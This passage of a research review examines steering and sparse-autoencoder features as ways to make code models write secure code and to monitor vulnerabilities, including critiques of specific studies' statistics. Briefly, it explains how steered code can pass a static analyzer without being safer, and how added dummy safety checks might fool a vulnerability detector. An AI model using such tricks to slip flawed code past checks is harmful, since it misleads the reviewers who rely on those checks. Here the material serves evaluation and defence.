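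Yan and Yao ran the knockout on the 256 heads with the most accurate probes for each weakness. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and causal effect never exceeded 0.072 in magnitude, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that the places where a model represents the difference between safe and vulnerable code do not drive its choice.

The correlation alone is weak support for this because it uses signed effects, so heads that promote vulnerable code cancel out those that promote safe code. Suppose eight heads, ordered from the most accurate probe to the least, have effects of +8, −7, −6, +5, +4, −3, −2 and +1. Heads with more accurate probes always have larger effects in absolute terms, yet the rank correlation between probe accuracy and signed effect is only 0.05.

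The ranks of the strongest heads are better evidence. For each weakness, the head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy among the 256 heads tested. It should have ranked near the top if accurate probes pointed to influential heads. The other 768 heads were not tested, so the result doesn't cover heads that have large effects but poor probes.

### Steering, one weakness at a time

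If the knockout finds the heads that matter, steering them should change the code more than steering the heads with the best probes. Yan and Yao took the average difference $v$ between a head's activations on safe and on vulnerable programs and added it while the model wrote:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They also built a method called DuoSteer, which adds a second direction at other heads. This one comes from comparing correct with incorrect programs, all of which CodeQL had accepted as safe.

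They tested the methods on 70 new tasks for path traversal, the flaw in the image-server example, and 51 for each of the other weaknesses. CodeQL checked each program for the relevant weakness, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the program did what the task required. The middle columns give the percentage of programs that CodeQL flagged.

| Weakness | Unsteered | Best-probe heads | Knockout heads | DuoSteer | Judged correct, unsteered → DuoSteer |
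|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 72.9 → 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 3.9 | 90.2 → 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 25.5 → 27.5 |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 → 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 58.8 → 94.1 |

Steering the knockout heads lowered the flagged share by 20.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for the best-probe heads. But the steering strengths differ, because Yan and Yao report each method at the setting with the best combined score for safety and correctness. On that score, the best-probe heads did better for three of the five weaknesses. For code injection, steering the knockout heads cut the share of correct programs from 25.5% to 9.8%. The knockout found heads with more influence on the output, but that influence isn't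 specific to security.

DuoSteer works better for some weaknesses than for others. CodeQL flagged 33 of the 51 unsteered programs for unsafe deserialization and none of the steered ones, while the share judged correct rose. For cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's script, the number flagged fell from 28 to 2. Yan and Yao chose the settings for these results on the test tasks, but choosing them on separate data gave nearly the same combined scores for both weaknesses. The average fall over all five weaknesses is 26.1 points. The abstract gives 26.9, apparently because it counts the small rise for certificate checks as a fall.

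For path traversal, DuoSteer made almost no difference to security. The number of flagged programs fell from 23 to 21 of 70, which is well within chance, and fewer programs worked. In a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the number flagged fell from 20 to 18. The whole-layer probes still agreed with CodeQL on at least 71% of path-traversal programs, so a signal can agree with an analyzer about a weakness and be nearly useless for changing how often the model writes it.

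Path traversal may be hard to fix by steering because it has no standard repair. Most deserialization repairs swap one function for another, but GPT-4.1 could identify no single kind of change in 64% of the path-traversal pairs. Averaging over such different repairs may leave no consistent direction. This explanation is hard to test with only five weaknesses, and code injection doesn't fit it well, because its repairs are also mostly substitutions but steering helped much less than it did for deserialization. The difficulty isn't limited to steering, since *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) lists path traversal among the weaknesses that resist both security hints in the prompt and later repair.

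### One direction for security in general

In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) built a single direction for all weaknesses, because a separate direction for each is of little use against weaknesses nobody thought of. They showed a model a secure and a vulnerable program, labeled (A) and (B) in varying order, and asked it to choose between them. They then recorded the activations once with the secure answer appended and once with the vulnerable one, and averaged the difference across pairs. Using more than about 50 pairs hardly changed the result.

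They built a direction for functional correctness the same way, using working programs and copies with a planted bug. The cosine between the correctness and security directions was 0.02 in Llama 3.1, 0.09 in Llama 2, 0.19 in Code Llama, 0.30 in StarCoder2 and 0.44 in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the size of DeepSeek's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the overlap in DeepSeek is larger than chance would explain. Its "secure code" direction may partly mean "good code". The overlap could also come from the question format, since both directions involve choosing the better of two programs.

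Wendlinger and colleagues tested steering on 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python that cover 34 CWEs. Unit tests checked whether the programs worked, and the static analyzers CodeQL and Sonar each checked whether they were secure. Steering raised the share of programs that passed all three checks in all six models, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 the share rose from 49.7% to 52.9%, while steering with random directions of the same length gave 49.0%, so the gain doesn't come from disturbing the model alone. But the published confidence intervals reflect repeated runs on the same 91 prompts, so the gain could easily differ by a few points on new prompts.

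For cryptography, one direction had a larger effect. Lu and colleagues scaled all their repair vectors to equal length and extracted the direction that the vectors had most in common. Steering with it raised the share of programs that followed the security policy by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points. The gain was 2.3 to 9.7 points when the programs also had to parse or compile and contain the required operations.

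When Lu and colleagues built the direction without the kind of misuse being tested, the share of secure programs still rose by 3.9 to 13.2 points. So the repairs have a usable part in common, although they differ greatly from each other. Every task concerned cryptography, so these results are not evidence that the same direction would prevent an SQL injection or a buffer overflow.

Yu and colleagues instead kept a separate correction $\Delta s_j$ for each of nine weaknesses. At each token, if a probe for weakness $j$ classifies the activation as vulnerable, the method adds $a(t)\,\Delta s_j$, where $a(t)$ shrinks as the text grows so that corrections don't accumulate. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of programs that passed CodeQL rose from 76.8% to as much as 85.7%. For the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions, the best gains were only 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points.

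The closest work to steering a labelled SAE feature is *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming* (El Husseini, Izza and colleagues, 2026). Their tool, THEA, intervenes when Llama 3.1 accesses representations that contribute to vulnerable code. Lu and colleagues describe these representations as SAE features. THEA improved security by about 15% across 30 kinds of vulnerability on the CyberSecEval benchmark. Buffer overflows fell by 43% and SQL injections by 30%, but weak random numbers by only 11%. For cases like the last, El Husseini and colleagues propose using the same signals to warn the user instead.

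These studies disagree about where in a model to intervene. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) describes a security signal that persists until the final layer, where the pressure to produce fluent, well-formatted code overrides it. Adding a vulnerability-specific vector at that layer reduced insecure output by up to 74%. Yu and colleagues also got their best results at the last block. Wendlinger and colleagues, however, found the largest effects around layers 13 to 15 of 32 and almost none in late layers, and Lu and colleagues also steered at middle layers. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, steering can work at several layers. Success at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stores or loses its knowledge of security there.

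### Are models "often aware" of the flaws they write?

Wendlinger and colleagues state that models are "often aware" of security flaws while generating them. If so, a feature that fires on a model's own vulnerable code could be used to flag the flaw as the model writes it. Their test compares the activation at each token with the security direction. Their example is a function that hashes passwords securely and a version that uses MD5, a broken hash function. The three tokens that align best with the direction are all in the secure function, and the three that align worst are all in the MD5 version.

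That is one example. Wendlinger and colleagues say "often" but don't report how many generated programs they examined, in what share of them the alignment dropped at the flaw, or how often it dropped in sound code. MD5 is also an easy case because its name alone is a well-known warning sign, which a flaw like a missing `+ 1` lacks.

Wendlinger and colleagues' other evidence comes from code they supplied to the model. Activations for secure and insecure choices separate clearly at layer 15 of Llama 3.1. Vulnerable programs also cluster by type of flaw, though less distinctly than the paper's description suggests. A classifier that used the plotted coordinates to distinguish four types had an F1 of 0.72 at layer 14, but only 0.44 to 0.48 at layers 20 to 25, where they say the types emerge.

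Yan and Yao's probes come closer to providing a count, because they classify code that the model itself wrote. But they average activations over the finished program, so they may be detecting something the model computed only after writing the flaw. A proper test would use activations only up to the flaw, compare the signal there with the signal at the same point in a sound answer to the same prompt, and report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

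Sandoval makes a similar claim based on behaviour, that a model which has just written a vulnerability will often name it when asked. Yu and colleagues found the opposite for several small models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B recognised 23% of the vulnerable functions and 74% of the safe ones, which is no better than guessing. Code Llama 7B recognised 64% of the vulnerable functions but only 10% of the safe ones. A model with that bias would report a flaw in most of its own programs whether or not they had one, so Sandoval's observation is weak evidence without knowing how often the model also reports flaws in sound code.

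### Why an analyzer is a risky judge of steered code

A clean report from an analyzer is weaker evidence than an alarm, as CodeQL's recall figures showed. Steering makes this worse because it can change what the analyzer depends on. Suppose 40 of 100 programs are vulnerable and CodeQL catches 34% of those, about 14. Steering could repair those 14, leaving 26 vulnerable programs, or only rewrite them in a form that CodeQL's queries miss, leaving all 40. CodeQL would report no vulnerable programs in either case. Yan and Yao acknowledge this problem by calling their measure the rate of detectable vulnerabilities.

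A steered program can pass in several ways without being safer:

- It does nothing. Wendlinger and colleagues put a comment about security at the start of each prompt for StarCoder2, and the model often wrote only comments in reply. The programs had a security rate of 81.7%, but only 19.6% passed the unit tests.
- It hides from CodeQL that an attacker controls the data, as in the `img(name)` version of the image server.
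- It exchanges one flaw for another. Replacing `pickle.loads(data)` with `eval(data)` would remove the deserialization alarm, but an attacker could still run code. Yan and Yao count only alarms for the weakness under test.
- It doesn't compile. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026) found that 27% to 46% of the C programs by three unsteered models failed to compile. It reports these programs separately instead of counting them as secure, which every steering study should do.

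Circular scoring adds to the risk, because Yan and Yao use CodeQL both to sort the programs that define their safety direction and to score the steered code. A direction towards "code that CodeQL accepts" would fit the sorted programs and also improve the steered code's score. Wendlinger et al. and Yu et al. built their directions from pairs labelled in other ways, so this objection applies less to their gains.

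Stronger steering can raise an analyzer's security score while making the code less functional. When Wendlinger and colleagues tripled the steering strength for Llama 3.1, the security rate rose from 66.5% to 67.4%, but the share of programs that were both secure and functional fell from 52.9% to 48.4%, slightly below its level without steering. When Yu and colleagues stopped their corrections from fading, the share of programs that CodeQL accepted rose from 84.3% to 85.8%, but the pass rate on ordinary coding exercises fell from 82.0% to 69.6%. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026), which edits a model's weights instead of its activations, also reports that strong steering damages function.

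### Functional tests, second analyzers and running the code

Functional tests catch programs that pass a static analyzer by doing nothing, but only if they are run on the same programs. Yu and colleagues measured security on one set of prompts and function on the separate HumanEval exercises, so their results can't show whether the programs that CodeQL accepted worked. The headline gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 in function also come from two different variants of the method.

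Yan and Yao check the same programs for both, but their combined score multiplies the two rates:

$$\text{score} = C\,(1 - V),$$

where $C$ is the share judged correct and $V$ the share flagged. This equals the share of programs that are both correct and unflagged only if the two properties are independent. If half the programs are correct, half are unflagged and no program is both, the score is 25% although the true share is zero. For their two best results this hardly matters. With $V$ at 0% for deserialization, the score is exact, and for cross-site scripting the true share must be between 78.4% and 82.3%. For code injection, it could be anywhere from 0% to 27.5%.

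Unit tests were available for three of the five weaknesses, and they broadly confirm GPT-4.1's verdicts. DuoSteer raised the pass rate for deserialization tasks from 62.7% to 88.2%, so the large fall in alarms for those tasks doesn't come from empty or broken programs. It lowered the pass rate for cross-site scripting tasks from 86.3% to 78.4%.

Wendlinger and colleagues require both CodeQL and Sonar to accept a program. This is stricter than using CodeQL alone, because Sonar may catch a flaw written in a form that CodeQL's queries miss. Programs whose flaws both tools miss still pass, and a false alarm from either tool is enough to reject a program.

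Running an attack gives stronger evidence than static analysis, but none of these steering studies used a fuzzer or a sanitizer to judge the code. The closest test is by Wendlinger and colleagues, who steered four models on CWEval, a benchmark of over 100 tasks in five languages that checks security by running the program. The table compares each model's gain in the share of CWEval programs that were both functional and secure with its gain on the 91 prompts scored with static analyzers.

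| Model | Gain with static analyzers | Gain with checks that run the code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 → 52.9 (+3.2) | 13.6 → 16.8 (+3.2) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.8 → 60.3 (+7.5) | 16.8 → 20.1 (+3.3) |
| Code Llama 7B | 42.1 → 48.2 (+6.1) | 19.0 → 20.1 (+1.1) |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2 → 48.7 (+4.5) | 17.0 → 18.9 (+1.9) |

Steering still produces gains when the programs are tested by running them, so the gains can't all come from superficial changes to the code. They are smaller than the gains in the first column for three of the four models, but the tasks differ and far fewer unsteered programs passed to begin with, so the table doesn't show how much of the first column's gain was superficial. A cleaner comparison would apply both kinds of test to the same steered programs. For C code, the second test could compile each program with AddressSanitizer and fuzz it, which would catch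 an overflow like the one in `copy_string` however it was written.

Steering a model away from "secure" provides another check without a new tool. A program can avoid an alarm by doing less, but it usually has to contain the risky construct to raise one, so omission can't explain a large increase in alarms. In all five of Lu and colleagues' models, this steering lowered the share of secure programs by 11 to 29 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder the share fell from 64.2% to 50.4% while the share of valid programs hardly changed, so broken code can't account for that drop. Wendlinger and colleagues' general direction gave a less consistent result. Reversing it lowered the share of secure and functional programs in four models and raised it by just under a point in the other two.

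## When a feature and an oracle disagree, what does that show about the label?

Even a good feature will disagree with an oracle about many programs, often because the oracle is wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 functions with independent errors, the two disagree about 1,112. The oracle is wrong about 741 of these and the feature about 371. Anyone who blamed the label for every disagreement would reject a feature that is more accurate than its oracle. The possible causes of a disagreement depend on whether the feature or the oracle responded.

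### The feature fires and the oracle is silent

The oracle may have missed a real defect, which is likely with a low-recall tool like CodeQL. The label may also cover more than the oracle checks. For example, a feature labelled "unsafe code" can fire correctly on an SQL injection while a query for buffer overflows reports nothing.

If the function has no defect that the label covers, something else activated the feature. The feature may respond to text about errors, such as a comment about a crash, or to risky-looking names, such as `strcpy` or `unsafe_copy`. The label is then wrong, even if the feature also fires often on real defects.

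The label may also be right and the model wrong. Programmers who know what an overflow is sometimes see one where there is none, and a model might make the same mistake. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a philosophical paper on whether language models' internal states can be about the world, holds that nothing counts as a representation unless it can misrepresent. Suppose a feature fires on a safe `strcpy` call whose length check is forty lines earlier. If the model missed the check, moving the check next to the call should stop the feature from firing, whereas a feature for the name `strcpy` would keep firing.

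### The oracle reports and the feature is silent

When an oracle reports a defect and the feature does not activate, the report may be a false alarm, in which case the feature is correctly inactive. If the defect is real, the label may be too broad, as "buffer overflow" would be for a feature that responds only to missing terminator bytes.

The feature may also fire outside the lines that contain the defect. *On the Use of Fine-grained Vulnerable Code Statements for Software Vulnerability Assessment* (2022) examined 1,782 vulnerable functions and found that on average 14.7% of their lines were vulnerable, and that 55% of the functions had only one vulnerable statement. A test that accepts firings only on those lines can therefore penalise a correct signal, as with the `copy_string` overflow.

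The choice of layer also matters. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B handles the first letters of words in *A is for Absorption* (2024). After layer 17 of 26, the model had already copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and changing the activation at the word itself had little effect.

Finally, the model may not represent the defect at all, perhaps because the excerpt omits the code that would reveal it. An inactive feature isn't enough to show this. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that information can be present in the activations even when a particular SAE unit is inactive, because a different unit may carry it.

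### When another feature covers the case

An SAE can divide one concept among several units, which is called feature splitting. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one unit for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". Splitting does little harm if the researcher notices it, because the two units together still detect the letter. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), splitting gets worse as dictionaries grow.

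Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a unit that seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it never fired on "short". A unit for "short" fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main unit's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the property. Setting this unit to zero damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other unit did. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component of its direction before setting the unit to zero.

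The training penalty on active units causes absorption. An SAE could represent "short" with two units, one for the word and one for its first letter. If the unit for the word also includes the direction for the letter, the SAE can rebuild the activation just as accurately with that unit alone. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" unit that doesn't activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss whenever one property always implies another, and they found it in every SAE they tested.

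Defects have the same structure, because every missing terminator byte that causes an overflow is also a memory error. A "memory error" feature might therefore be silent on missing terminators precisely because the SAE has a separate unit for them. To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues divide the number of absorbed cases by the number that a probe on the full activation classifies correctly:

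$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases where an unexpected unit carries the property}}{\text{cases that the probe gets right}}.$$

A case counts only if all the expected units are inactive and one other unit has by far the largest effect, so the rate is probably too low.

Newer training methods reduce absorption without eliminating it. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that lowers the absorption rate in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B from about 0.20 to 0.19 at the weakest setting tested and to 0.04 at the strongest. These figures come from the first-letter test, and absorption could be more or less common among kinds of bugs.

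In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) treat one feature per concept as an ideal that real SAEs don't reach. If a dictionary has more units than concepts to represent, some units must go unused or share a concept with others. A researcher therefore has to look beyond the labelled unit before concluding that a model misses a kind of bug.

### Five tests that separate the causes

These tests go roughly from cheap to expensive:

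1. Repair only the defect. A feature for the defect should go silent or become clearly weaker.
2. Rewrite only the surface, by renaming variables, deleting comments or adding irrelevant lines. The feature should respond as before.
3. Run an oracle of a different kind. After a static analyzer, this could be a fuzzer with a sanitizer to look for a missed defect, or a bounded proof to check a suspected false alarm.
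4. If the defect is real and the feature is silent, look at neighbouring units, later tokens and other layers, and train a probe.
5. Have people check a random sample of the disagreements without knowing which side responded.

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, combined the first two tests on CodeBERT, a small code model that they trained to detect vulnerabilities. One function that reads ZIP files lacked several length checks. CodeBERT flagged the repaired version but not the faulty one. The researchers then left the bug in place and added wordless comments as long as the repair. CodeBERT flagged this version too, so extra length was enough to trigger a warning.

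In the same comparison on 133 pairs where the repair had made the function longer, CodeBERT gave the faulty version the higher score in only 12% of pairs. Padding the faulty version to equal length with real comments from unrelated functions raised the figure to 83%. Other padding gave 71% (unused variables), 51% (comments written by a language model) and 28% (comments made of hyphens), so the padding itself clearly affects the score. The 83% alone is therefore weak evidence that CodeBERT recognises the flaws once length no longer interferes, and a surface test needs several kinds of padding.

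For the fourth test, researchers can adapt the method Chanin and colleagues used for first letters. They trained a classifier on the most useful SAE unit, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. If an extra unit raised F1 by more than 0.03, they treated the concept as split. When a probe on the full activation was right about a word but all of these units were silent, they set the other active units to zero one at a time to see which one the model relied on.

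That last step is harder for bugs, because it requires a model whose answers depend on the defect. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, the written verdicts of six open models favoured the right version in only 50–57% of 1,000 pairs. Probes on the same models' activations favoured it in 81–82%, although they relied partly on recognising added code. If a model's verdict hardly depends on the flaw, removing the unit that represents the flaw may not change the verdict.

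A successful probe doesn't prove that the model represents the defect either. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises this problem for probes that locate cities or date historical figures. Text about places in the same region tends to share vocabulary about language, culture and weather, so word associations may be enough to locate them. For code, a classifier trained on the words in the same functions can serve as a control, and only the probe's improvement over that baseline is evidence about the model.

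In the blind check, reviewers should also see some functions whose status is already known. Tian and colleagues included such controls when people rated texts on which features had failed to fire. The raters accepted 96% of the 24 texts that activated the feature and rejected all 16 that belonged to a different feature, so their other ratings deserve some trust. For code, the controls could be confirmed bugs and their repairs. In the example of 10,000 functions, a sample of 100 on which only the feature fired would contain about 64 faulty functions, compared with about 31 in a sample of 100 that only the oracle flagged.

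### Four short functions

Suppose a feature has the label "out-of-bounds write" and the first oracle is a static analyzer. The array `a` in `clear` has `n` elements.

```c
int add_tax(int price, int tax) {
    /* was crashing: buffer overflow */
    return price + tax;
}

void clear(int *a, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) a[i] = 0;
}

void greet(void) {
    char d[5];
    strcpy(d, "hello");
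    puts(d);
}

void copy_short(const char *s) {
    char d[6];
    if (strlen(s) < 6) { strcpy(d, s); puts(d); }
}
```

The responses in the table are invented, but each is plausible.

| Function | Feature | Analyzer | Result that settles the cause | Consequence for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add_tax` | Fires | Silent | The feature goes silent when the comment is deleted | Counts towards renaming it "talk of overflows" |
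| `clear` | Fires | Silent | The feature goes silent when `<=` becomes `<`, and a sanitizer confirms the overflow | None; the analyzer missed a defect |
| `greet` | Silent | Reports | A sanitizer confirms the overflow, and another unit fires here but not after `d[5]` becomes `d[6]` | Narrow it, or score the two units together |
| `copy_short` | Silent | Reports | A proof finds no overflow for any valid string | None; the report was a false alarm |

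`add_tax` has no defect to repair, so the test relies on the surface rewrite. The analyzer can easily miss the error in `clear`, because the function doesn't include the array's length. To expose the error, a test harness has to supply an array of exactly `n` elements, and the sanitizer then stops the program at the write just past the end. In `greet`, the word "hello" needs six bytes, including its terminator. An analyzer that reports every `strcpy` into a fixed buffer would also flag `copy_short`, although the length check just before the call makes it safe.

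If no other unit responded to `greet`, the next step would be to train a probe to separate `d[5]` from `d[6]` in many similar functions. If the probe succeeds and beats the word-based baseline, that would suggest that the model has the information in a form this SAE doesn't isolate. If it fails at every layer and token, the model probably doesn't represent this kind of overflow. In both cases, the label needs to exclude this kind of overflow.

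One function isn't enough to judge a label. The label should be narrowed if the feature passes the repair test for some kinds of defect but consistently doesn't respond to others. It should be renamed if a different description, such as "talk of overflows", better predicts when the feature fires on new programs. It is refuted as a label for the defect if repairs don't change the feature's activation when length and names are held constant. For example, a feature that fires equally on `clear` with `<=` and with `<` might be a feature for loops over arrays.

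A new label needs to be tested on new programs, because a description with enough exceptions, such as "out-of-bounds writes, except in short functions, plus comments about crashes", can fit any set of results after the fact.

### The "safety detectors" of Gemma 2 2B

These tests can help examine a claim about how a model recognises vulnerable code. Al Atiiq and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B classify 472 functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable, and traced which parts of the model contributed to its classifications. They concluded that the model relies mainly on "safety detectors", attention heads that respond to safe patterns such as bounds checks, and classifies code as vulnerable when these heads don't respond.

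The evidence for the label is an importance score that compares each head's attention on vulnerable and safe functions:

$$I = (\bar{m}_{\text{vuln}} - \bar{m}_{\text{safe}}) + 0.5\,(\bar{H}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{H}_{\text{vuln}}).$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average of the largest attention weight, and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention. A negative score means sharper attention on safe code. The five top-ranked heads all have negative scores, as low as −0.49.

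Function length alone could produce such scores. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so in a longer function they tend to be spread over more tokens. If a head attended equally to every token, whatever the code, its largest weight would be $1/n$ and its entropy would be $\ln n$ for a function of $n$ tokens. In PrimeVul's training data, vulnerable functions average 1,508 tokens and the others average 342. At those lengths, the head's score would be about −0.74, more extreme than that of any head on the list. Real heads don't attend evenly, so length would affect them less, but in the same direction.

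The same problem affects the counts of active units, which are probably totals over all tokens. In the middle layers, where Al Atiiq and colleagues say detection happens, the counts are three to five times higher for vulnerable functions. PrimeVul's vulnerable functions are on average 4.4 times as long as the others, so length could explain the whole difference. The difference is larger in some other layers, where length may not explain all of it. A second measure, the overall size of the activation vector, generally did not differ between the two groups in layers 4 to 23.

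Function length is an unusually strong cue in PrimeVul. Bian and colleagues ranked its test functions by length alone and got an AUROC of 0.813, close to CodeBERT's 0.836. When they compared only functions of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.502 for length and 0.670 for CodeBERT.

Al Atiiq and colleagues also removed parts of the model. In their best-known result, removing layer 11 lowered the accuracy of vulnerability detection from 100% to 6%. The accuracy started at 100% because they ran these tests only on functions that the model had already classified correctly. Their percentages are consistent with a test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions it classified correctly, the intact model recognised only 35% of the vulnerable functions in the dataset and 94% of the safe ones.

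| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still called vulnerable (of 83) | Safe functions now called vulnerable (of 222) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 23 (28%) | 12 (5%) |
| Layer 7 | 16 (19%) | 82 (37%) |
| Layer 10 | 16 (19%) | 7 (3%) |
| Layer 11 | 5 (6%) | 78 (35%) |
| 20 selected neurons in layer 7 | 42 (51%) | 13 (6%) |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 51 (61%) | 11 (5%) |

The test uses only examples the model initially answered correctly, so any disturbance can only lower the score. If a model usually answers "safe", a disturbance is also most likely to disrupt its rarer answer, "vulnerable". Al Atiiq and colleagues don't report removing randomly chosen neurons or heads for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to security.

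With layer 11 removed, the model flags 35% of the safe functions as vulnerable but only 6% of the vulnerable ones. If it had simply lost the ability to distinguish the two groups, it would flag similar shares of both. Removing the layer seems to have disrupted its verdicts in some other way.

The most direct test of the "safety detector" label was removing the layer 0 head, fifth on the list of safety detectors. If the model infers danger from the absence of a safety signal, removing a safety detector should make it call more functions vulnerable. After the removal, the model's answer changed to "vulnerable" for 11 safe functions, but to "safe" for 32 vulnerable ones. For this head, that is the opposite of what we would expect if the label were right. The paper doesn't report removing the other four heads on the list.

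Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide a flaw by adding irrelevant safety checks, and adding such checks would also be a good way to test the label. If a head detects safety checks, it should respond when someone adds `if (s == NULL) return NULL;` to the faulty `copy_string`, even though the overflow remains, but not when they add a comment of the same length. Until someone runs this test, "attends more sharply in shorter functions" describes these heads as well as "safety detector" does.

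### Should a label match the outside property or the model's own concept?

Suppose that after all five tests, the researcher finds that a feature fires on both real overflows and safe copy operations with no visible length check. One view is that the label "buffer overflow" has failed. The other is that the label was a first guess at the model's concept, which the researcher has now learned is "copying without a visible check".

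One argument for the outside property is that a label such as "buffer overflow" has a fixed public meaning, so a reader who hears of an overflow feature will assume that it detects overflows. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) asks that a representation be accurate, as well as used by the model, before it counts as a belief. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria from the philosopher Harding, which require that activations carry information about a property and that the model use this information for its task.

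A second argument is that a label which changes to fit every firing can never be wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates this with an example in the tradition of the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light activates the same internal state as a dog, the state might represent "dogs or badly lit horses" rather than dogs. But if a state represents whatever activates it, no activation is a mistake. In the same way, the label "overflows, or safe code that contains `strcpy`" could excuse every false alarm.

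On one philosophical account, a state represents what it has the function of detecting. In a language model, that could be actual errors or code that people would treat as wrong, depending on the training. Predicting the next word of public text rewards detecting what people would treat as wrong at least as much as detecting actual errors. Training on the results of running programs rewards detecting whether the code works. Actual errors are therefore a more natural standard for judging the label when a model has had a lot of this kind of training.

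The best argument that a feature tracks the model's own concept is that models may not use human categories. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that even concepts people and machines seem to share would turn out to differ on careful inspection. It also warns that researchers want to see human concepts in networks, and proposes inventing new words for the machine's concepts. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes a model that often merges distinct kinds of incoherent sentence into "paradox", and suggests that a shared signal for violated expectations might be the cause.

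Claude's "code error" feature could be similar. It fires on a misspelt variable, on a request to print a message −1 times and on a script that exits with a failure code. No compiler puts these in one category, but the label "something here is not going as intended" covers all of them. A CodeQL query is also only its author's approximation of a defect, so a mismatch between the feature and CodeQL may reveal something about the model, the query or both.

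This view is only useful if evidence could show that the new description is wrong. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) sets out conditions for saying that a state is about the model's own processing, and they also apply here. The feature should generalise as its proposed content would, the rest of the model should use it as information, and the content should be distinguishable from the cue that activates the feature. A feature for "copying without a visible check" should fire on unchecked copies made with `strcpy`, `memcpy`, hand-written loops or functions with new names. If it fires only on the letters `strcpy`, that description is wrong.

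The feature's effect on the model's output is further evidence about what the feature represents. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that labels based on activating texts describe when a feature fires but not what it does. They multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the feature makes more likely. If a "code error" feature mainly promoted words such as "Traceback" and "Error", that would support the rival label "an error message comes next". The method is often uninformative, because by their criteria only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens. For those features, tests supported the predictions. In 88–100% of pairs, removing one of them changed the score of its main token more than removing a comparable feature did.

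For describing how a model works, the model's own concept is the better target, provided that the new label passes tests on fresh programs. Many claims about monitoring, however, concern the code itself, and these need the outside property:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| "The monitor catches 60% of buffer overflows" | The feature has that recall on real overflows |
| "An alarm is a good reason to block a change" | Its precision is high at the base rate of real code |
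| "No alarm means no overflow" | Its recall is nearly complete, with no cases lost to other units |
| "The model knew that its code was unsafe" | The code is unsafe, and the model represented this while writing it |
| "The model treats this code as suspicious" | The feature matches the model's own concept, and the model uses it |

A feature for "copying without a visible check" could support the last claim even if most of the code it flagged was safe. It could also help a reviewer decide where to look first. But a company that used it to certify that programs have no overflows would miss every overflow that occurs despite a visible but incorrect check.
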